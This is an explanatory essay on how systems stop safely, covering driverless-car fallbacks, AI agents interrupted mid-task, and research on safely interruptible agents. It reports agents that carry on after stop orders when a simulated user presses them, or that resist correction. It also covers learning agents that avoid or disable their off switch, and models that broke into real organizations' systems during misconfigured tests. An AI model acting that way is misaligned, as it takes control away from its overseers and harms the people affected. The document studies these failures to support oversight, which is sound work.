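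Simulations cannot reveal every problem, so the New Horizons team also rehearsed on the probe itself. In 2012 they ran the busiest 22 hours of the flyby sequence, and in 2013 they ran a longer part of it. These rehearsals used fuel, and the team left out the parts that could have pointed instruments at the Sun. A live test of Hitomi's thruster safe mode would also have carried some risk, because the wrong settings would have started the same spin. But controllers could have run the test during a ground contact and limited the firing to a few seconds.

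The people who operate a spacecraft also need to practice recovering from faults. NASA describes an exercise in which Cassini's spacecraft manager simulated a safe-mode entry shortly before an important engine burn, to see whether the team could recover in time. In a 2006 exercise, the team rehearsed its response to a power switch trip that stopped Cassini from sending data. The same kind of fault occurred the following year, around the time of the mission's only close flyby of the moon Iapetus, and the team recovered nearly all the observations.

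## Driverless cars: when stopping in the road is the hazard

A spacecraft in safe mode can wait for days because nothing is likely to run into it. A driverless car that stops and calls for help is in traffic, where other drivers have to avoid it and an ambulance may need to get past. Moving out of the way can be worse, as it was in San Francisco in 2023, when a driverless taxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then tried to clear the lane and dragged her along the road. Two years later, driverless taxis in the same city got in the way of firefighters when they stopped to wait for instructions.

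### The minimal risk condition

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the place and condition in which such a car ends up. It comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, and means a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system brings a car to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates the safety of this condition. The risk does not have to be the lowest available, and safety is explicitly outside the scope of J3016.

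Other standards disagree about whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state. A 2021 draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, treats the two as the same, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a minimal risk condition is "not necessarily safe". It is only the condition that the car's safety mechanisms bring about when the car cannot complete a trip, and its risk may be higher than people accept. In their own example of an automated car, they assume the condition is safe but say that proving this for real roads needs further research.

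A car with a fault has several ways to end its trip. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reproduces the levels that Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, used for its driverless taxis. In order of what they demand from the car, the responses are:

| Response | What still has to work | Where the car ends up |
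| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop quickly in the lane | Braking, without the main driving system | Wherever the fault happened |
| Slow down gradually and steer clear of danger spots | A secondary driving system | Out of junctions and similar places |
| Pull over | The main driving system, with reduced performance | At the side of the road |
| Finish the trip and drive to the depot | Nearly everything, within stricter limits | Off the road |

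A more serious fault leaves a driverless car with worse places to stop. The car can almost always stop in its lane, but it then depends on other drivers to avoid it. To reach a better place, such as a gap at the kerb, it needs an accurate picture of its surroundings, which the Cruise car did not have.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped in less than two seconds. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

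Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out a programmed response to a collision, but the response rested on wrong information:

| What the software had to establish | Its conclusion | The facts | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which part of the car made contact | The side | The front | It chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
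| Where the person was | It had lost track of her | Under the car | Nothing prevented the car from moving |
| Whether the car was already in the outermost lane | No, because the map mislabelled the lane's edge | Yes | It looked for another place to stop |

The first two errors had the same cause. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was too close to the car for its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect most of her. It detected only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software did not keep classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference to what followed, because after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

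Exponent calls the mistaken identification of a side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. If either error had not occurred, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

A side camera also showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and nearly four seconds after the impact, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software did not connect any of this with a trapped person. The car stopped only because it registered the inconsistent speeds of its wheels as a malfunction. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

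Each of the two programmed responses suits a different kind of collision. An emergency stop is right when somebody may be under the car. After a glancing blow from another vehicle on a fast road, pulling over is better, because an emergency stop would leave the passengers where the next driver could hit them. Cruise had designed the pullover manoeuvre to get the car away from moving traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets, may also have influenced the design.

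Pulling over is much harder to defend when the car may have hit a person. Even if the impact had been on the side, someone lying next to the car could have been in the path of its rear wheels. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman accepts that clearing the lane is desirable, but he recommends waiting briefly for remote staff after any collision. Cruise's remote operators in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but by then it was already moving. On a street with a 25 mph limit, standing still for ten seconds would have been a small risk by comparison. Koopman's recommendation assumes that a remote operator is free to answer.

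### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of how its cars handled a power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it is making the safest choice, a check Waymo introduced as a precaution when its service was small. During the power cut, so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited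 in the road for an answer.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that at least three cars hindered the emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire. The SFCTA also said that Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff in one case.

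SFCTA also says that over 1,500 of the company's cars stalled. That figure seems to come from a count of stoppages, and one car can stop several times. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stoppages may have happened away from those signals.

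Having driverless cars wait for answers from remote staff is a sensible precaution, but it can stop much of a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 40 questions a minute. On a normal day each car sends one question an hour, which makes about 13 a minute across the fleet, and waits are short. In a power cut, each car sends a question after every ten minutes of driving. At first that makes 80 questions a minute, twice what the staff can handle, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are waiting and the other 400 are sending 40 questions a minute. Half the fleet is then stationary at any moment, and each car waits ten minutes for an answer. The model leaves out cars stuck behind other stopped cars.

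In the model, the company could clear the queue by doubling its staff or halving the number of questions. Waymo has concentrated on reducing the questions. At a hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said that the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that the cars need not contact remote staff at junctions where the lights are out. This removes a human check, which seems reasonable if the cars handle such junctions as well as Waymo says.

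Waymo also told the city that it had given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how many cars each remote operator looks after or how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a company manager could not say how many extra people Waymo had hired to handle surges and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. Without such figures, the supervisors could not judge how the company would cope with an emergency that raises questions the new instructions do not cover, such as an earthquake.

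### Wuhan, 2026

The stoppage in San Francisco began with a failure outside the cars. On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan, China, because of what the police called a "system failure". Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic officer as saying that it affected at least 100 cars. The Republic describes it as the first mass shutdown of driverless taxis reported in China.

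Some of the cars stopped on elevated ring roads. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one man spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with trucks passing on both sides. His calls for help from the car's screen disconnected automatically. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. The police reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports some minor collisions, and videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars.

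A stationary car is much more dangerous in fast traffic. Research cited in Exponent's report for Cruise indicates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds and then brakes fairly hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 38 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 97 metres from 80 km/h. A stop in the lane that is tolerable on a city street may therefore be an unreasonable risk on a ring road.

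Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, according to the trade site EVMagz, which noted that Baidu had not yet given a cause. If the network was at fault, the cars' brakes, steering and sensors presumably still worked, and most of the cars should have been able to pull over or at least leave the fast lanes. Stopping in the lane would then have been a design choice rather than something the fault made unavoidable.

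### One car and a whole fleet

When one car stops in a lane, drivers go round it, a remote operator attends to it at once, and a crew soon takes it away. This help is shared, so it runs short when many cars stop together. If a company has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars takes five hours. The stopped cars also delay the crews. Together, the cars can block every lane of a street or both routes an ambulance might take, which separate breakdowns would rarely do.

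Stopping can therefore be acceptable for each car but not for the fleet, much as each power station in Spain had a reason to disconnect. Testing one car at a time will not reveal this. The cars share software, maps, a network and remote staff, and a problem with any of these can stop them all. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that such failures may be harder for operators than isolated accidents.

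Most rules for the fallback manoeuvre are about a single car. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping with a driver on hand. If the driver failed to take over, the original version required the car to slow down within its lane, switch on its hazard lights and stop. A later amendment allowed it to change lanes first. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles is stricter and requires the vehicle to stop in the safest place it can reach. California's AB 1777 comes closer to addressing fleets. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. This would help firefighters at a known address, but a company whose cars have lost their network connection could not comply.

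There are also times when a company should take its whole fleet off the road. Koopman thinks Cruise should have done so after the collision in 2023. Ordering every car to stop where it was would have caused the kind of obstruction later seen in San Francisco and Wuhan. Waymo eventually used a better method during the power cut, telling its cars to pull over and park and then bringing them back to their depots in waves.

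Waymo says it decided on its own to withdraw the cars, to keep the streets clear. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he had phoned one of the company's chief executives that day and asked him or her to remove the cars immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (2025). Either way, the withdrawal required a working connection and cars that could still drive. If a fleet may lose its connection, each car needs to have the instruction to park stored in advance.

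## Interrupting an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent that stops halfway through a task can leave records, payments and messages in a state that harms people, much as a driverless car can by stopping in a busy lane. Suppose a firm with 10,000 customers has an agent move them from an old billing system to a new one. The agent works in five steps:

1. Freeze all changes to customers' accounts.
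2. Copy the records to the new system.
3. Switch billing, which means turning off charging in the old system, turning it on in the new one and lifting the freeze.
4. Email customers to explain the change.
5. Delete the old records.

What a stop leaves behind depends on how far the agent has got:

| Last step finished | What is left | Who is harmed | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze | Accounts that nobody can change | Customers who want to cancel or replace an expired card | Undo: lift the freeze |
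| Copy | Two sets of records, with the accounts still frozen | The same customers, for longer | Resume soon, or undo: delete the copy and lift the freeze |
| Switch | A new system charging customers who know nothing about it | Customers who take the charge for fraud | Resume: send the emails |
| Emails | Old records that no longer do anything | Almost nobody | Check the new records, then resume |
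| Delete | A finished move with no originals to check against | Customers whose new records contain errors | Compensate: correct each bill and refund the customer |

Undoing only part of the work can be worse than leaving it alone. If someone lifts the freeze after step 2 but keeps the copy, customers' next changes go only into the old system. An agent that later resumes at step 3 would switch billing to outdated records.

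An agent can also be stopped partway through a step. If it is stopped after turning off charging in the old system but before turning it on in the new one, neither system charges the customer. With the order reversed, a stop between the two actions would leave both systems charging. A missing charge is usually easier to correct than a double one, so the agent should turn off charging in the old system first. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a valve should fail open or closed.

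The best place to stop is after the emails. This is a safe interruption point, meaning that stopping there leaves nothing in a harmful half-finished state. The firm can leave the task there for weeks, although storing the old data costs money and privacy law may limit how long the firm can keep it.

### All or nothing

Databases handle this problem well for work that stays inside them. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, a property called atomicity. The usual method is a write-ahead log, in which the database records each change on disk before making it. When the database restarts after a crash, it uses the log to repeat the changes of every transaction that had finished and reverse those of every transaction that had not. If a power cut interrupts a bank transfer, the database therefore cannot take £100 from one account without adding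 it to the other.

If the whole move between billing systems were one transaction, the firm could stop the agent at any moment. But the transaction would lock the records for hours, and the two billing systems and the email service keep separate logs.

Two-phase commit extends a transaction across several databases. A coordinator first asks each database to prepare. A database that votes yes has recorded enough to finish or reverse the change, but can no longer do either on its own. If all vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise it tells them to abort.

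If the coordinator stops after the votes but before announcing its decision, a database that voted yes is "in doubt". It cannot safely commit, because another database may have voted no, or abort, because the coordinator may already have told another database to commit. It has to keep the records locked and wait. If the agent were the coordinator, stopping it at that moment could leave records locked in both billing systems. Keeping the decision in a log that another program can read reduces this danger, but few web services let outside programs take part in two-phase commit.

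### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They divided a long task into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gave each a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets its effect. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, so the task finishes; or
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some j from 0 to n − 1, so the system compensates for every step it finished, in reverse order.

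After a stop at step 3, the second sequence would switch billing back, then delete the new records, then lift the freeze if it is still on. Deleting the new records first would leave customers with no working billing.

This guarantee is weaker than atomicity because other people and programs can see the intermediate states and act on them. If the new system charges a customer between T₃ and C₃, C₃ has to include a refund, and the customer's bank statement will show both the charge and the refund. C₃ also has to carry back any changes that customers made in the new system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensation is even harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has given a customer a discount in the new system, undoing the first agent's work could erase that discount.

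The guarantee also assumes that the compensations eventually succeed and that something is still running to carry them out. If a stop button kills both the agent and the recovery program, the firm is left with the effects of T₁ to Tⱼ, and none of the compensations run.

Researchers have adapted sagas to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find each compensating operation and the data it needs, and the model can get either wrong. This seems a serious weakness because the compensations run after something has failed. For a routine job such as the billing move, the firm's engineers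 could write and test the compensations in advance.

### Where rollback ends

Rollback restores something the system controls to an earlier state. A firm can change its own record of an email to a customer from "sent" back to "not sent", but the message is on the customer's mail server and the customer may have read it. The firm can compensate only by sending a second email, which does not help a customer who has already acted on the first one, for example by telling the bank to pay a different account.

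*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing cloud software, sorts actions into four types that also fit the billing move:

| Type | Meaning | Step in the billing move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restartable | Safe to run again | Copying, if each new copy overwrites the last |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Freezing accounts |
| Compensatable | Needs a separately written remedy | Switching billing |
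| Irreversible | Nothing undoes it | Emailing customers; deleting the old records without a backup |

The design blocks irreversible actions unless a human operator authorizes them, with the caveat that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, the firm can lift the freeze on Wednesday, but that does not help a customer who could not cancel on Monday.

A sent email can't be taken back, but a system can delay sending it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds outside effects until it has checked the whole group of actions and committed to it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar system. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the agent make the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and reports to the agent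 only that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

In the main test of this idea, the agent tried to send an email in a task that then failed or that the system abandoned. The researchers ran 500 trials with each method:

| Method | Unwanted emails that went out |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
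| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also blocked every unwanted email, but needed more code for each tool. The last row is the most useful warning because it shows that the protection depends on someone correctly labelling what each tool does.

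The advantage was less clear when the researchers made tool calls fail at random. At a 30% fault rate, a retail customer service agent finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with checkpoints, and at most two with most of the other methods. The researchers also built their own versions of the rival methods instead of running the original systems.

Holding effects back does not work for every task. An agent cannot hold back a question to a customer if it needs the reply to continue. Atomix also cannot release several irreversible effects as a single unit. It sends them one after another, so a stop partway through 10,000 emails leaves only some customers informed. The agent or its successor then needs a record of which messages went out.

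Unplanned effects can also outlast an agent's run. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during misconfigured security tests. Ending a test could not undo what a model had already done outside it. Yet the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### The last request before the stop

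An agent may be stopped while it is waiting for an answer. Suppose it has asked the new billing system to charge a customer £50, and somebody kills the agent before the reply arrives. The charge may have gone through, failed or still be on its way. Whoever takes over doesn't know which, and so is in doubt like the database in two-phase commit.

Repeating a request is harmless if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set this customer's plan to Basic" is idempotent, but "charge this customer £50" is not. A billing service can make charges safe to repeat by accepting a unique key for each charge. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the earlier result without charging again.

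*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' performance on the same tasks with and without a fault in which a service makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. The main study had 2,880 such pairs, covering 12 office and cloud tasks and two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.7% of the pairs where they had succeeded without it. Simply retrying duplicated a real effect, such as a payment, in 53.3% of trials.

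Adding keys to every request reduced the duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services recognized the keys. Those three produced no duplicates. The use of small models is a limitation, but larger commercial models showed the same gap between normal success and recovery. This is plausible because a better model cannot make a service recognize a key.

Looking up whether the charge exists may not settle the question either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an empty result can mean the request is still in progress. A retry at that moment could charge the customer twice. Many services also offer no way to cancel a request after accepting it. The safe choices are to wait until the first request can no longer take effect, retry with a valid key, or hand the case to a person.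 Meanwhile, the agent can continue work that does not depend on the answer.

Zhu and colleagues had two language models choose among such actions in simulated tasks. With advice from a planning program, the models reached a verified finish in 30 of 58 runs, compared with 9 of 58 with only the evidence. But the planner was given in advance every way each service could fail and how long a late change could take, information a real firm would rarely have. In a separate comparison without language models, three simpler methods did as well as the planner.

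### Choosing where to stop

Programmers faced a smaller version of this problem with threads, the parts of a program that run side by side. A thread that is changing shared data holds a lock, which keeps other threads away until the data are consistent again. Java originally had a command, Thread.stop, that ended a thread wherever it was and released its locks. Other threads could then read half-changed data, with no sign that anything was wrong. Java's developers deprecated the command in 1998, advising programmers to stop using it.

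Java deprecated Thread.suspend at the same time because it paused a thread without releasing its locks, so other threads could wait forever. The account freeze in the billing example works like a lock. Stopping the agent and leaving the freeze on could likewise block other work on the account indefinitely. Lifting the freeze automatically partway through the switch would repeat the problem with Thread.stop, which released locks even when data was only partly updated.

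POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, handles interruption better. One thread can send another a cancellation request, but by default the request takes effect only when the second thread reaches a cancellation point. These points are mostly calls where a thread may have to wait, such as reading from a network connection, and programmers can add their own. A thread can postpone cancellation during work that shouldn't be interrupted. It can also register clean-up routines, which run in reverse order of registration when it ends, much like the compensations in a saga. But the request has no effect if the thread never reaches a cancellation point.

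An agent can check for a stop request in the same way, between units of work that leave things in order. The size of the unit then matters a great deal. Suppose freezing, copying and switching each take one second per customer:

| | All customers, one step at a time | One customer at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total time for the three steps | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| How long each account stays frozen | About 5 hours 33 minutes | About 2 seconds |
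| Longest wait for a safe interruption point | More than 8 hours | 3 seconds |

With the second method, the firm has to run both billing systems during the move and keep track of which one each customer belongs to. That extra work seems small compared with the benefit of being able to stop within three seconds.

Waiting for a safe interruption point makes sense when the harm the agent could do in the meantime is smaller than the harm of leaving the task half-finished. If the agent is copying prices wrongly, letting it finish with the current customer adds one more bill to correct. If it is deleting the wrong records, or an attacker has taken control of it, three seconds may be too long. The firm also needs a way to cut off the agent's access from outside, immediately in an emergency and after a short time limit otherwise. Staff can then use the log to repair whatever the agent left behind.

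### What agents do when people interrupt them

People who use agents a lot interrupt them more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) draws on use of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

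These figures are weak evidence of how much harm interruptions do in other kinds of work, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can discard a half-finished edit. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% of their actions to be irreversible. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions will cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending messages and making payments.

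In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues tested how well agents adapt to an interruption. They interrupted agents 60% of the way through 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map service, with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models from 2025, met the final request in 55% of tasks, and the weakest model did so in a little over 20%. Without the message, Opus would have met the final request in only 13%, because it would have lacked necessary information.

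In one failure, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times, then changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong journey. An agent that resumes the billing move could make a similar mistake if it relied on its memory instead of checking the accounts. However, the benchmark has no stop orders, and the agent always continues from where it was.

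*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios. In 67 of them, somebody tells the agent to stop, pause or wait for review before a pending operation. The settings include warehouse transport, medication dispensing and construction equipment. Another AI model then plays a user who presses the agent to finish, for example by pointing out that the job is nearly done. The agent fails if it carries on, even if it has said that it will pause.

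One of the AI judges found unsafe behaviour in 12.3% of these runs, averaged over 12 models. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, failed in 91% of its runs, which accounts for most of that average. The other 11 models averaged about 5%, and three of them never failed. The main judge, a different model, also rated failure to stop as one of the less common problems.

The judges' results differed much more for a related category, in which agents resist correction or respond to it slowly. The same judge flagged unsafe behaviour in 84.7% of those runs, while the main judge's results again placed the category among the lower-risk ones. Results from a single AI judge therefore warrant some caution.

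The larger limitation is that the test counts an agent as safe if it stops changing things, holds or cancels the pending work, saves its place and waits for permission to resume. In the billing move, an agent that did this after step 1 would pass even though 10,000 customers were locked out of their accounts. The workers at Seveso also stopped partway and left the rest for later. A better test would score the condition in which the agent leaves the task as well as whether it obeys.

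### More than a stop button

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closer to this view. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under Principle 8, interruptibility, people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

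The principle calls for graduated containment, in which the response depends on how serious the problem is. It cites an IBM scheme that starts by limiting how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. Redirection means changing what the agent is doing without ending the task. The principle also covers the agent's effects, so halting is not enough if those effects need reversing. Google Cloud, for instance, has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit.

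Most tasks, as people now build them, can't be safely interrupted "at any point". Nobody can reverse a sent email, and a pause is safe only where the task can be left unfinished without harm. But safe interruption at any point is a reasonable target for designers, who can add safe interruption points, delay irreversible actions and write compensating actions before the agent starts.

Graduated containment would suit the billing move. If the agent began to behave oddly, the firm could first slow it to one customer a minute. The firm could then block the tools for sending email and deleting records, while still letting the agent finish moving the current customer and lift that customer's freeze. If the firm had to kill the agent, a separate program would need to read the log and either finish or undo the move for the customer left partway through. Principle 8 makes whoever controls the agent's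 computing environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, and that may be the firm, its cloud provider or both.

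## Who decides how an agent stops

After someone presses stop, an agent may lose its access, follow a shutdown procedure that people wrote in advance, or choose for itself how to finish. Research on interrupting agents has mostly dealt with how to keep an agent from learning to avoid the stop button, rather than with what happens after someone presses it.

### Learning from interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to about 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the outdoor job matters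 more. Another agent might learn to disable the button used to shut it down.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An interruption has three parts:

- a trigger, I, which equals 1 when the agent should stop, for example because an operator has sent a signal;
- a probability, θ, that the agent obeys the trigger;
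- an interruption policy, the rules that the agent follows while interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping all motion.

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θI and its own policy the rest of the time. It is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it learns to act as well as it would if they were never going to interrupt it again. Such an agent neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

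Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is the value of the best next action, even if an interruption forces a different one. Learning about one policy while following another in this way is called off-policy learning. Sarsa, an on-policy method, instead uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next, including a forced one.

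Suppose carrying a box outside is worth 1, staying indoors is worth 0.6, standing still is worth 0, operators interrupt the robot half the time it goes outside, and the discount factor γ is close to 1. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside at about 1, while Sarsa estimates it at about 0.5, so only the Sarsa robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent explores enough. Sarsa is not, but a small change to its update rule makes it safely interruptible.

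The proof requires the agent to ignore some stop signals while it is learning, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring. The probability θ that it obeys a signal only approaches 1 over time. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − c/ln t, where t is the number of steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of signals after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that share, but people would still not want a machine that can hurt someone to ignore stop signals.

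Interruption is harder to handle with groups of agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is very close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which leaves Adam afraid to use his brake even though it still works.

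El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions do not distort what agents learn if each agent observes every agent's actions and uses a rule like Q-learning. The result fails for agents that observe only their own actions, because they cannot tell why the same action brings different rewards. It holds again if every agent receives a signal whenever any agent is interrupted and does not learn from those steps.

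### What the theory assumes

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility applies to any interruption policy, good or bad. For a robot carrying a heavy load upstairs, "stop all motion" and "put the load down on the landing" both satisfy it. "Safe" here describes what the agent learns from interruptions, so the designers still have to find a policy that keeps the robot and everyone near it safe.

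A well-known test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) has the same gap. A simulated robot moves through a narrow warehouse corridor where people often need to turn it off so that it does not collide with workers. Once interrupted, it stands in the corridor until the run ends. The score counts only uninterrupted runs, so blocking the workers' way does not affect it.

An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to make itself easy to interrupt. The billing agent, for instance, would freeze all 10,000 accounts at once if that were slightly faster than moving one customer at a time. Orseau and Armstrong recognize a related problem with scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. They want an agent to prepare for these to limit the harm, and think this may need "a completely different solution".

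### When doing nothing does harm

Researchers who try to stop agents from causing side effects, such as knocking over a vase while crossing a room, have had the same difficulty. A common method reduces the agent's reward for any difference between the world after its action and a baseline, the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off for one time step.

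This baseline is harmless only if being switched off is harmless. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive", for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggest instead using a policy already known to be safe, even if it performs poorly.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If side effects are measured against a baseline of doing nothing, the agent would lose no reward for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but they say it is hard to define such a baseline without reference to the task.

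How the penalty measures differences can also affect whether an agent disables its off switch. In one small simulation with a do-nothing baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options, probably because staying on gives an agent more options than being off.

Amodei and colleagues also describe a robot helicopter with a fixed override that spins the propellers to gain height if the helicopter gets too close to the ground. The override interrupts the learned behaviour without stopping the helicopter. This approach works well when designers know in advance the few things that could go wrong, but an agent running a power grid could fail in far more ways than designers could list.

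### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", turns this kind of override into a general design. According to Crenshaw (2008), Simplex combines the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally controls the system. A simple safety controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it when necessary. Engineers have to verify only the safety controller and the decision module.

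The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the safety controller can do this indefinitely. The module commonly switches a little before the system reaches the edge of this set of states, to allow for how far the system could move before the next check.

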